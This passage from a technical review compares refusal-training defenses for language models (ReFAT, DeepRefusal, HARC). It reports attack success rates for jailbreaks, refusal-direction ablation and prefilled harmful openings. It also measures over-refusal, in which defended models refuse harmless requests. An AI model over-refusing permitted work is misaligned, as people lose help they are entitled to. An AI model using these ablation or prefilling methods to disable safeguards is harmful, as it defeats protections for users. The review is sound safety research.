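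### Results on three models

Yu and colleagues tested the trained models on 400 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from AdvBench, a similar collection. Three classifiers judged the answers, and the table gives their average ASR in percent. In the last column, the attacker can change the activations directly and uses refusal feature ablation (RFA) itself.

| Model | Training | No attack | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-Jailbreaks | RFA |
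|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.07 | 7.13 | 53.3 |
| | Refusal training | 4.91 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.45 | 7.22 | 50.8 |
| | R2D2 | 4.77 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.30 | 6.27 | 43.9 |
| | CAT | 7.39 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.77 | 7.98 | 36.5 |
| | LAT | 3.25 | 9.06 | 20.7 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 45.0 |
| | ReFAT | 7.60 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.85 | 5.54 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 41.1 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
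| | Refusal training | 13.5 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| | R2D2 | 5.59 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 |
| | CAT | 9.71 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 |
| | ReFAT | 5.79 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B | None added | 28.7 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
| | Refusal training | 5.10 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.90 | 44.2 |
| | CAT | 4.35 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.10 | 9.35 | 64.4 |
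| | ReFAT | 5.17 | 11.6 | 8.75 | 6.54 | 9.90 | 18.8 |

The comparison with plain refusal training is the most informative because the data is the same and only the ablation differs. Refusal training alone did almost nothing against GCG on Llama-3-8B and little on the other two models. Adding ablation lowered ASR under GCG from 28.3% to 13.3% on Llama-3-8B, from 57.5% to 16.6% on Mistral-7B, and from 54.7% to 11.6% on Gemma-7B. PAIR shows the same pattern, but HumanJailbreaks does not. There, refusal training alone reached an ASR of 9.90% on Gemma-7B, and ReFAT did not lower it further.

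ReFAT's largest lead, under RFA, is also its least surprising result, because the model trained against nearly the same disturbance. Its lower ASR under GCG and PAIR is more informative, since those attacks work through the prompt and did not appear in training. On Llama-3-8B, AutoDAN and HumanJailbreaks are not useful for comparing defenses, because both got fewer harmful answers from the undefended model than the plain requests did.

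LAT and CAT both had a lower ASR than ReFAT under GCG on Llama-3-8B. CAT's lead was 1.5 points, or about 6 of the 400 requests, and ReFAT did better than CAT on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. LAT's lead was about 4 points, but Yu and colleagues used the LAT model its developers had released, so the training data differed as well as the method. They had no LAT results for the other two models, and R2D2 ran into memory and stability problems on Gemma-7B.

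If ablation were the worst case, training against it should protect about as well as training against any disturbance a search can find. LAT's result under GCG is weak evidence against this. LAT also barely helped against RFA, which had an ASR of 45.0% on the LAT-trained model, compared with 53.3% on the undefended model. Each method seems to protect best against disturbances like those used in its training.

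General ability changed little. Llama-3-8B fell from 65.9 to 65.2 on MMLU and from 7.24 to 6.98 on MT-Bench, and the other models changed by similar or smaller amounts.

Yu and colleagues also read some of the answers that Llama-3-8B gave under RFA. The original model tended to open in a friendly, compliant tone and then help. The ReFAT model often opened in the same tone but then declined or explained why the request was harmful. This would be a welcome change, because Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens. However, the evidence is a few sample answers, and the original tests did not include prefilled openings.

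### What the training costs

Each step of ordinary fine-tuning takes one forward pass, which computes the model's output, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients needed for training.

| Method | Forward passes per step | Backward passes per step |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 1 | 1 |
| ReFAT | 1.5 | 1 |
| CAT | 11 | 11 |
| LAT | 11 | 11 |
| R2D2 | 2,566 | 6 |

For Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction every four steps using 64 requests. That averages 16 requests per step, half the batch size of 32, which is consistent with ReFAT's extra half pass.

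Yu and colleagues report that R2D2 requires 1,700 times as many passes through the model as ReFAT, and that CAT and LAT require 10 times as many. The 1,700 figure counts only forward passes. With backward passes included, the ratios are about 1,030 and 9. By either count, the saving over R2D2 is large enough that it would decide the choice for many developers. The saving over CAT and LAT matters less, because fine-tuning on 10,000 examples takes little compute compared with training the original model.

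### Over-refusal, and the attacks that still worked

A model can lower its ASR by refusing more requests of every kind, so Yu and colleagues also measured how often the models answered harmless requests from XSTest. With ReFAT, this compliance rate went from 97.2 to 97.6% on Llama-3-8B, from 92.4 to 88.4% on Mistral-7B and from 89.2 to 88.7% on Gemma-7B. Plain refusal training also gave 88.4% on Mistral-7B, so the drop probably comes from the refusal data rather than the ablation.

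These figures come from a test on 100 XSTest requests, and the training data contained 150 others from the same collection. XSTest consists of small groups of requests built on similar patterns, such as harmless uses of violent words, so the training requests closely resembled the test requests. The scores show that ReFAT can avoid over-refusal on the kinds of requests included in training, but they are weaker evidence about other harmless requests that sound dangerous.

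The scoring may also be lenient. The compliance rates come from the same three classifiers that judged harm, and the released LAT model scored 98.0%. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) reported 60% for LAT on the same base model, using 50 XSTest requests and counting refusals by keyword. They used official models where these existed, but the two teams may not have tested the same LAT model. Even so, the 38-point gap makes it risky to treat ReFAT's 97.6% as an absolute rate.

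A second check used 5,700 MMLU questions, none of which should lead to a refusal. The ReFAT versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B refused 0, 2 and 6 of them, respectively. This rules out indiscriminate refusal, but it is a weak test of whether the models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, because exam questions rarely do.

Yu and colleagues examined GCG prompts that still jailbroke the ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B. Many had moved the conversation into a language other than English, or into colloquial English that is rare in training data. The researchers suspect that the harmless instructions used to compute the refusal direction were too uniform, and they recommend a more varied set. This is plausible, but they blame the Alpaca instructions from their earlier analysis, whereas the training loop draws its harmless requests from the training data. The model may instead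 be vulnerable because little of the training data was in other languages or styles. More varied refusal examples would then help as much as a better estimate of the direction.

### What a searched disturbance does to the refusal direction

Training that disturbs the activations can also change the refusal direction, which affects how a tester should attack the trained model. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in three versions of Llama-2-7B: the original chat model, one with adversarial training on the input embeddings, and one with LAT at the fourth layer.

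The researchers computed the difference in layer 14 activations between the harmful and harmless request in each of 100 pairs. They applied singular value decomposition to these differences, which splits a set of vectors into perpendicular components ordered by how much of the variation each explains. They also ablated each model's own refusal direction and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused.

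| Version of Llama-2-7B | Variation in first component | Variation in second component | Still refused after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

In the LAT model, two components accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with 54% in the original model. Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions. Of the refusal vectors they tried, the one computed from the LAT model was the most effective against all three versions. They conclude that LAT concentrates refusal so that a single vector captures it better, which helps an attacker who takes the vector from the LAT model itself.

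Embedding-space training clearly did best when each model was attacked with its own vector. But the measurements don't establish that LAT made the model more vulnerable, because LAT and the original model differ by only 3.5 points and their 95% confidence intervals overlap.

The explanation also has a gap, because most of the added concentration is in the second component, and removing one direction should leave much of a second one intact. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that refusal can be spread out in a layer where its direction has little effect on behavior, and concentrated in another where the direction has a strong effect. How concentrated the representation is therefore isn't enough to tell how easily an attacker can disable it.

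LAT also comes in two versions. Abbas and colleagues used the original, whereas the model in the ReFAT comparison was trained with a later version that aims the disturbance at particular harmful behaviors. Both studies still found that LAT gives little protection against removal of the refusal direction.

To test ReFAT properly, the attacker should compute the refusal direction from the model after ReFAT training. A direction from the original model may no longer match the one the trained model uses, which would make the defense look stronger than it is. Yu and colleagues define their RFA attack only by the ablation formula, which doesn't specify which model the direction came from. If it came from the original model, the drop from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B may overstate how well the defense works. A thorough test would also try other layers and token positions, and more than one direction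 at a time.

### Attempts to repeat the results

Coalson and Hong wanted to include ReFAT in a comparison of defenses but left it out because it had no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce the published results. They did test LAT and CAT, the baselines that came close to ReFAT in the original study, on five models against six prompt-based attacks, three of which they optimized against each defended model. Both blocked most attacks, with an average ASR of 2.1% for LAT and 4.5% for CAT, although over-refusal was high on several of the models.

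A model trained with its refusal direction removed might spread refusal over several directions or just move it to a new one. The geometry of refusal left this question open, and Coalson and Hong's own method bears on it. They train the model in ten rounds. In each round, they search for its current refusal direction, add it to a list, and train the model to refuse with every direction on the list removed. For comparison, they also train a version with only the newest direction removed in each round, which is closer to ReFAT.

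On Llama-3-8B, the researchers tested both versions by ablating the directions found during training. With all ten removed, ASR was 1% for the model trained with the whole list ablated. For the model trained with one direction ablated at a time, ASR rose steadily as more directions were removed, reaching 97%. Several of this model's directions could trigger refusal, but they did not work independently of one another. Ablating one direction at a time during training apparently lets the model fall back on earlier ones, so it never has to learn to refuse without all of them.

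ReFAT also removes only the current direction, so it may have the same weakness. The comparison is indirect because ReFAT recomputes its direction every four steps instead of once per round, and it ablates only half the time. An attacker would also need to find all the directions in the finished model, which is harder than keeping a list of them during training, as the researchers did.

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, retrained ReFAT and got much worse results. They used eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and trained each defense three times with its published default settings. The attacker has the defended model's weights, computes the refusal direction from that model and permanently edits the weights to remove it. This is the kind of test needed in light of the LAT findings. The table shows classifier harm scores averaged over the models, from 0 to 1, where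 lower is safer. These scores are not directly comparable with ASR.

| Attack | No defense | ReFAT | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction removed | 0.455 | 0.643 | 0.436 |
| One direction removed, with an offset (ACE) | 0.462 | 0.563 | 0.043 |
| Several directions removed (SOM) | 0.418 | 0.518 | 0.139 |
| Automated search over removal settings (Heretic) | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.506 |
| Prefilled answer opening | 0.339 | 0.503 | 0.003 |

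ReFAT did worse than no defense against four of the five attacks, including the removal of a single direction, which it trains against. LAT again gave almost no protection against that attack. LAT's low scores on the other attacks are partly due to refusing too much. On Llama-3.2-1B, the LAT model refused 86% of the harmless test requests.

On Qwen2.5-7B, prefilled openings produced a harm score of 0.10 without a defense and 0.53 with ReFAT. When Brugere and colleagues added training on prefilled openings, the score fell to 0.20, still above the undefended model's. If ReFAT had taught the model to refuse deep into an answer, it should have needed less help from this extra training. The result weakens the hopeful reading of the sample answers from Llama-3-8B, in which the ReFAT model began in a friendly tone and still refused.

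These numbers are not conclusive. The J.P. Morgan researchers who reported them were promoting a rival defense, which came first in their comparison. ReFAT has no official code, so they also had to decide for themselves how to implement the ablation used in training. ReFAT may have left a model less safe than before because their version differs from the original, or because fine-tuning on new refusals and answers damaged safety training that had worked better. The Qwen2.5-7B model still gave coherent, direct answers and kept its MMLU score, so the training had not simply broken it.

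The outcome also varied by model. Brugere and colleagues combine safety, answer quality and knowledge into one score. ReFAT scored lower than the undefended model in five of eight cases and higher in the other three. One of the models that improved was a slightly newer version of the Mistral-7B used in the original study, and its score rose from 0.25 to 0.37. With the settings that suited the three models in the original study, ReFAT may therefore work on some models and fail on others.

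The original experiments are the only good evidence that ReFAT works, and their ablation is well controlled. But one outside team could not reproduce them, and another got nearly the opposite result. Until someone can test the original code or trained models, no one can tell whether the method is fragile or the later implementations were wrong.

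## DeepRefusal: removing the refusal direction at random during training

DeepRefusal builds on the same idea as ReFAT and, unlike ReFAT, has public code. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a model to refuse while removing its refusal direction at randomly chosen layers and token positions. They also begin some training answers with a harmful opening, so the model has to return to a refusal after it has started to comply.

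### Where and how often training removes the direction

Before training, Xie and colleagues compute one refusal direction from the original model, selecting it with Arditi and colleagues' procedure. They use this same vector at every layer throughout training.

Two random draws decide where to remove it. Each layer $l$ has a draw $Q_l$, which equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Each token position $t$ within the layer has its own draw $M_{l,t}$ with the same probability. The activation becomes

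$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\; \hat r \hat r^{\top} h_t^{(l)}$$

Ablation happens only where both draws are 1, which is a fraction $p^2$ of all places. Xie and colleagues chose $p = 0.5$, so it happens at one place in four. In a 32-layer model such as Llama-3-8B, a given position then loses its refusal component at eight layers on average, and has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of never losing it. The layers in between can write the component back, so the model is trained both to rebuild it and to refuse without it.

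Within a layer, DeepRefusal removes the refusal direction from the attention output, the output of the small neural network and the residual stream. Ablating the two outputs stops the layer from adding to the refusal component, and ablating the residual stream removes what earlier layers have added. The pseudocode applies the ablation at every token position, although the text describes the targets as positions in the answer. The printed objective also applies the ablation to harmless conversations, which ReFAT does not do.

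### Training on answers that have begun badly

The harmful openings come from Qi and colleagues, who used them to counter shallow safety alignment. Ordinary refusal training mostly changes how answers begin, whereas a training example with a harmful opening works on the continuation directly. It presents a harmful request $x'$ and the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $y'$, and it rewards the model for producing a refusal $y$ from that point:

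$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x', y'_{\le k}; h')\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x; h')\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the answer and $h'$ is the randomly ablated activations. The opening has 20 to 25 tokens, and $\alpha$ is 0.2, as in Qi and colleagues' work. As printed, the second term covers only harmless requests $x$ and their answers, but the training data also includes harmful requests followed directly by a refusal, which presumably belong in that term too.

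Because the ablation is active throughout, the model sometimes has to recover when its answer already has a harmful opening and part of its refusal signal is missing, a combination ReFAT never trains on.

The small training set contains 2,000 harmful requests, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 harmless requests that tend to provoke refusals. One pass with LoRA took about 45 minutes on a single GPU.

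### Results by model and attack

Xie and colleagues tested four models on 500 harmful requests, or 100 for GCG. The table gives ASR in percent. In the "original direction" attack, the attacker removes the refusal direction computed from the model before the defense was applied. In the "own direction" attack, the attacker removes a new one computed from the defended model. CircuitBreaker is an alternative training method that disrupts the activations behind harmful answers, often producing garbled text as a side effect.

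| Model | Training | Human-written templates | CodeAttack | GCG | Original direction removed | Own direction removed | Prefilled opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None added | 7.0 | 87.1 | 24.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 86.8 |
| | Harmful openings only | 4.5 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| | CircuitBreaker | 0.5 | 45.7 | 0.0 | 48.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| | DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
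| Llama-2-7B | None added | 7.6 | 49.0 | 34.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 30.1 |
| | Harmful openings only | 2.5 | 1.2 | 20.0 | 16.3 | 80.6 | 0.2 |
| | CircuitBreaker | 2.0 | 42.1 | 24.0 | 7.9 | 66.0 | 5.4 |
| | DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 82.8 | 86.5 | 82.0 | 94.8 | – | 95.8 |
| | Harmful openings only | 10.1 | 92.5 | 40.0 | 4.0 | – | 0.6 |
| | CircuitBreaker | 1.0 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | – | 0.6 |
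| | DeepRefusal | 1.5 | 73.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |
| Gemma-7B | None added | 10.6 | 89.6 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 78.9 | 17.5 |
| | Harmful openings only | 2.5 | 73.9 | 2.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 | 0.2 |
| | CircuitBreaker | 1.0 | 9.8 | 0.0 | 27.8 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| | DeepRefusal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

(For Mistral-7B, the "original" direction comes from a version that had already gone through refusal training, and the paper gives no results for each model's own direction.)

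DeepRefusal and the models trained on harmful openings alone were trained on the same data, so the difference between those two rows comes from ablating the refusal direction during training. The difference is largest under direction removal and CodeAttack, and small under prefilled openings, because training on harmful openings already stops most prefilling attacks.

The original direction is essentially the vector that training removed, so low numbers in that column mostly confirm that the training worked. Removing the defended model's own direction is the harder test, as with ReFAT, and this attack still succeeded 36.9% of the time on Llama-2-7B.

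The CodeAttack results are harder to interpret. Chua and colleagues found its prompts nearly indistinguishable from harmless ones on both the harmfulness and the refusal direction, so training a model to refuse without the refusal signal shouldn't help much. It didn't on Mistral-7B, where the attack succeeded 73.5% of the time, but the attack almost never worked on the other three models. Those models may have learned to use some other sign of harm, or they may refuse any request written in that code format. Xie and colleagues report no test on harmless requests in the same format, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

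On Llama-3-8B, the researchers also removed directions built in other ways. Two came from Wollschläger and colleagues' work on refusal cones. Removing them gave ASRs of 90.6% and 46.8% on the undefended model, and 0.0% for both on the DeepRefusal model. Removing a third direction, perpendicular to a trained classifier's boundary, gave 66.9% on the undefended model and 1.3% on the DeepRefusal model. The paper doesn't specify whether these directions came from the original or the defended model, and the Llama-2-7B result shows how much that can matter.

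DeepRefusal also made Llama-3-8B more robust to harmful requests in other languages, reducing the ASR from 20–29% to below 1% on 440 translated requests in each of five languages. This is encouraging because many of the GCG prompts that still broke ReFAT had moved the conversation out of English, although plain translations are a much weaker attack than GCG.

General knowledge barely declined. Llama-3-8B's score fell from 63.8 to 63.6 on MMLU and from 75.4 to 72.4 on GSM8k, a set of grade-school math problems. Conversation quality declined more. MT-Bench scores fell in all four models, from 6.89 to 5.94 in Llama-3-8B. Refusal training on the same data without the ablation also lowered the scores, to 6.27 in Llama-3-8B, so the ablation is only part of the cause.

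Xie and colleagues contrast this with CircuitBreaker, under which Llama-3-8B's GSM8k score apparently dropped to 42.84. However, their table gives the same MMLU and GSM8k scores, to two decimal places, for CircuitBreaker on Mistral-7B. One of the two rows was probably copied by mistake, so the claimed damage to Llama-3-8B may not be real.

### An outside test

Coalson and Hong included DeepRefusal in their comparison on five models. Its ASR averaged 3.3% over six prompt-based attacks, between LAT and CAT. Its highest ASR was 26.0%, for PAIR on Gemma-2-9B. But the DeepRefusal version of Gemma-2-2B answered only 34% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 98% for the undefended model.

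When Coalson and Hong removed the difference-in-means direction from models trained with DeepRefusal, the attack succeeded on 16.0% of requests for Llama-3-8B and 1.0% for Llama-2-7B. Xie and colleagues had found 0.2% and 36.9%, respectively. The two teams used different requests and may have computed the new direction at different layers and positions, so the attack's success seems to depend heavily on such details. When Coalson and Hong used a direction found by gradient search instead, the success rate rose to 37.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 0.0% to 22.0% on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 93% on the undefended models.

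This gives some support to Brugere and colleagues' objection that ReFAT and DeepRefusal harden a model against only one estimate of the refusal direction. Harmful and harmless requests remain separable in the activations, so an attacker can estimate another direction from different prompts, another layer or another token position. Brugere and colleagues did not test DeepRefusal. In Coalson and Hong's results, changing the estimate clearly helps the attacker on two models, though the defense still blocks well over half of the attempts.

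### What each part contributes

Xie and colleagues retrained Llama-3-8B with parts of the method left out or changed. The table shows ASR in percent.

| Training | CodeAttack | GCG | Own direction removed | Prefilled opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 58.8 | 62.0 | 83.5 | 82.7 |
| Harmful openings, no ablation | 46.7 | 50.0 | 77.7 | 3.0 |
| Ablation, no harmful openings | 5.2 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 83.7 |
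| Both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Separate direction for each layer | 6.7 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 0.4 |
| Direction recomputed during training | 7.5 | 14.0 | 75.8 | 76.2 |

Training with harmful openings protects against prefilling, and training with ablation protects against removal of the refusal direction, but each gives almost no protection against the other attack. GCG was the only attack that required both parts, since either one alone left its attack success rate at 50% and together they lowered it to 2%. The GCG numbers come from 100 requests, but DeepRefusal averaged 3% over three runs with different random seeds, so the gap is not due to chance in a single run.

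Results for Coalson and Hong's own defense, which removes several directions and uses no harmful openings, support the same conclusion on Llama-3-8B, where its ASR was 83.5 to 87.5% with 5 to 25 tokens prefilled. On Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, however, its ASR never exceeded 5.5%, so some models learn to recover from a harmful opening without being trained on one. It is less clear how well DeepRefusal protects against longer openings, because those used in its training stop at 25 tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on harmful openings still failed on many requests when they prefilled 500 tokens.

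The ablation probability has a larger effect than its range suggests, since the share of ablated places grows with its square:

| $p$ | Places ablated | GCG | Original direction removed | Own direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50.0 | 76.6 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 34.0 | 56.6 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 22.0 | 11.1 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 2.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
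| 0.7 | 49% | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

(At $p = 0.5$, removing the model's own direction succeeds 3.3% of the time here and 0.2% in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference.)

At a removal probability of $p = 0.1$, most positions in a 32-layer model never lose their refusal component, and the model learns little. Above 0.5, safety barely improves, but the model refuses far more harmless requests, up to half of them at $p = 1$. One likely reason is that a model always trained without the direction learns to refuse on weaker evidence, and the original refusal signal then adds to this tendency when the model is used. Xie and colleagues chose 0.5 as the best balance. They seem to have chosen it using the same attacks they report for Llama-3-8B, so that model's results may be slightly inflated.

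At a probability of 0.3, training has moved refusal to a new direction rather than spreading it over several. The original direction has lost most of its importance, but an attack using a newly computed direction still disables refusal 73.5% of the time. At 0.5, neither attack works, which looks more like spreading. The pattern at 0.3 resembles the main result for Llama-2-7B, where the two attacks scored 0.0% and 36.9%, so the right probability may differ between models.

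### Why one fixed direction did better

The attack success rate under direction removal rose to about 76% when DeepRefusal recomputed the refusal direction during training, as ReFAT does, or used a separate direction for each layer. Training without ablation gave almost the same rate.

Xie and colleagues explain that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed their two criteria: adding the direction should cause refusal, and removing it should prevent refusal. A direction that fails the second criterion is useless for this training, because removing it leaves refusal intact and the model has nothing to recover from. The fixed direction had met both criteria before training began. The same explanation could apply to using a separate direction for each layer, because most layers' own directions are probably weaker than the best one overall.

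The test also favors the fixed version because the attack removes a single direction at every layer, which is what that version was trained to withstand. A model trained with a different vector at each layer did not encounter this disturbance in training.

A fixed refusal direction should fail if training shifts refusal to a different direction. One pass of LoRA on a few thousand examples may not change the model enough for that to happen, at least in Llama-3-8B.

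These results don't show that DeepRefusal is better than ReFAT, because Xie and colleagues did not run ReFAT. They tested a version of DeepRefusal that recomputes the refusal direction, as ReFAT does, but still chooses layers and positions at random. Attacks that prefilled the opening of the response succeeded against this version 76.2% of the time, compared with at most 3% for every other version trained on harmful openings. Either the unstable directions undid the training on harmful openings, or this version was not trained on them.

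The published ReFAT results for Llama-3-8B are an ASR of 13.3% under GCG and 10.4% under refusal feature ablation. The recomputed version has a similar ASR under GCG (14.0%) but a much higher one under ablation (75.8%). Different data and judges are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The implementations may differ substantially, or Yu and colleagues may have ablated the original model's refusal direction. A fair comparison would train models with both methods on the same data and compute a new direction from each finished model.

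### Repetitive refusals and the single direction

Both defenses are based on the assumption that refusal depends heavily on one direction. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Andrey Labunets looks for the cause of this dependence in the training data, where refusals tend to begin with the same few words.

When a model trains on the first token $r$ of a refusal, the gradient with respect to its last-layer activation is

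$$g = Wp - w_r$$

where $p$ is the model's current probability for each token, $W$ holds one vector per token in the vocabulary, and $w_r$ is the vector for $r$. If every refusal starts with "I", every gradient contains the same term $-w_r$, and training pushes all harmful requests the same way.

Stable rank measures how concentrated a set of vectors is. It equals 1 when they all lie along one line and grows as they spread out. For the first tokens of the refusals, it is one divided by the share of the most common token. It is therefore 1 if all refusals open with the same token, 2 if the most common token opens half of them, and 16 if 16 opening tokens are equally common.

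The experiments use OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. In one experiment, Labunets took small training steps on different first tokens and measured how the activations moved. Steps toward a refusal moved the activations along the refusal direction, and steps toward compliant or random text moved them the opposite way. This was clearest in a middle layer, where the refusal direction strongly affects behavior.

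Labunets then fine-tuned models on 40 harmless chemistry questions paired with refusals that began in 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different ways, and compared the models once each refused about 60% of the questions. With more varied openings, the refusal activations spread over more directions and ablating a single direction had less effect. The largest drop in the refusal rate from ablation during training was 0.55 with 8 openings and 0.375 with 16.

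Labunets's tests were very small, using one 1-billion-parameter model, with 40 English prompts in the fine-tuning test and 80 in the related tests without fine-tuning. The attack was stronger than usual because the attacker computed the direction from the same prompts it was used on. But Labunets did not try removing several directions at once, which is the obvious way to attack a model whose refusal has spread across several directions. Adding varied refusals to DeepRefusal's training data would take very little work, though Labunets considers them unlikely to be a complete defense on their own.

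## HARC: tying recognition of harm to refusal

HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) strengthens the refusal signal during training, whereas ReFAT and DeepRefusal remove it so that the model learns to refuse without it. Chua and colleagues based HARC on their finding that jailbreaks often suppress either recognition of harm or the tendency to refuse while the model reads the prompt, and that recognition of harm usually returns during the answer. They fine-tune the model to make both signals strong whenever a request is harmful, so either one should be enough to cause a refusal.

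### The hinge loss

For each request, training measures two cosine similarities. The first, $p_{\text{harm}}$, compares the activation at the last token of the request with the harmfulness direction. The second, $p_{\text{ref}}$, compares the activation at the last marker token of the chat template with the refusal direction. On harmful requests the loss is

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

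and on harmless ones it is

$$L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

The margin $m$ is 0.5. This is a hinge loss, which shrinks in a straight line until a projection reaches its target and stays at zero from there on. Some invented projections show how it works:

| Request | $p_{\text{harm}}$ | $p_{\text{ref}}$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, both signals strong | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
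| Harmful, recognized but weakly refused | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 |
| Harmful, poorly recognized | -0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 |
| Harmless, but sounds dangerous | -0.2 | 0.3 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 |

In the second row, training pushes up only the refusal signal, because the harmfulness signal has already passed the margin. In the last row, it pushes the refusal signal down, so the same loss can reduce over-refusal.

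The targets are close to the values chat models already produce on easy requests. Zhao and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, the average cosine with the refusal direction was 0.57 for requests the model refused and -0.14 for requests it accepted.

HARC applies the same loss to the answer, using the average activation over its first 32 tokens and the two answer-side directions. This is meant for attacks such as PAIR, where the model may detect the harm only while writing. However, the paper doesn't specify which answers it computes this loss on for harmful requests. The training data pairs those requests with refusals, and if the loss is computed only on these, the model gets no training in stopping an answer that has begun to comply.

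The word "coupling" also overstates what the formula does. The loss adds two separate terms, measured at two different tokens on the prompt side, and nothing in it makes refusal depend on recognized harm. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that the coupling arises only indirectly, over many training steps. As geometric evidence that it does arise, they report that after training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were more alike in the trained layers and later layers, and DAN and PAIR prompts had moved toward ordinary harmful requests on both axes.

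A causal test would add the harmfulness direction to harmless requests before and after training and check whether the trained model refuses more often. Zhao and colleagues found that, in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B, adding this direction caused far fewer refusals than adding the refusal direction, so the refusal rate would have plenty of room to rise if training tied recognition of harm to refusal.

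### Keeping harmless answers the same

Two more terms complete the objective. One trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, as ordinary refusal training does. The other keeps its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model, by comparing the two models' next-token probabilities at every position of a harmless answer:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \operatorname{mean}_t \sum_y p_{\text{base}}(y)\, \log \frac{p_{\text{base}}(y)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(y)}$$

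This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. Suppose the original model gives one token a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and the tuned model gives each 0.5. The divergence is then about 0.08. The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{prompt}} + L_{\text{answer}} + L_{\text{refusal text}} + 10\,L_{\text{KL}}$$

This term has a weight of 10, so the small change in this example adds 0.8 to the loss, twice as much as the weakly refused request in the table. Chua and colleagues gave the term the most weight because they consider general ability the easiest to damage in fine-tuning.

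### Choosing layers and updating directions

The coupling loss applies only in layers where harmfulness and refusal are clearly distinct. Writing $v$ for the prompt-side directions and $w$ for the answer-side ones, each layer gets the score

$$\begin{aligned}\text{score} = {} & (1 - |\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, v_{\text{ref}})|)\,(1 - |\cos(w_{\text{harm}}, w_{\text{ref}})|) \\ & \times |\cos(v_{\text{harm}}, w_{\text{harm}})|\,|\cos(v_{\text{ref}}, w_{\text{ref}})|\end{aligned}$$

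The first two factors are large when harmfulness and refusal point in different directions, and the last two are large when each concept keeps a similar direction from prompt to answer. At layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-7B, the last two factors are only 0.19 and 0.10, so the score can't exceed 0.02 whatever the first two are.

Training starts with the two best-scoring layers and increases the number to four over the first 1,000 steps. The search excludes the earliest and latest layers. It selected layers 25 to 28 in Llama-3.1-8B and 21 to 24 in Qwen-2.5-7B. These are the last four eligible layers in each model, so the selection may reflect the cutoff as much as the score.

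Every 200 steps, HARC computes new directions from the partly trained model, blends them with the old ones (30% new, 70% old), and scores the layers again. Blending, which ReFAT doesn't use, plausibly guards against the instability that seems to have ruined the version of DeepRefusal with recomputed directions. When training succeeds in a layer, that layer's two directions become more alike, which lowers its score. Chua and colleagues report that the choice of layers nevertheless stabilizes after about 1,000 of the 4,000 steps.

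They also measured the four directions in Mistral-7B, Phi-3-14B and Gemma-2-9B and found a broadly similar structure, although harmfulness and refusal were less distinct at the prompt in Mistral. The results for models trained with HARC cover only the Llama and Qwen families.

### Strengthening a signal or learning to do without it

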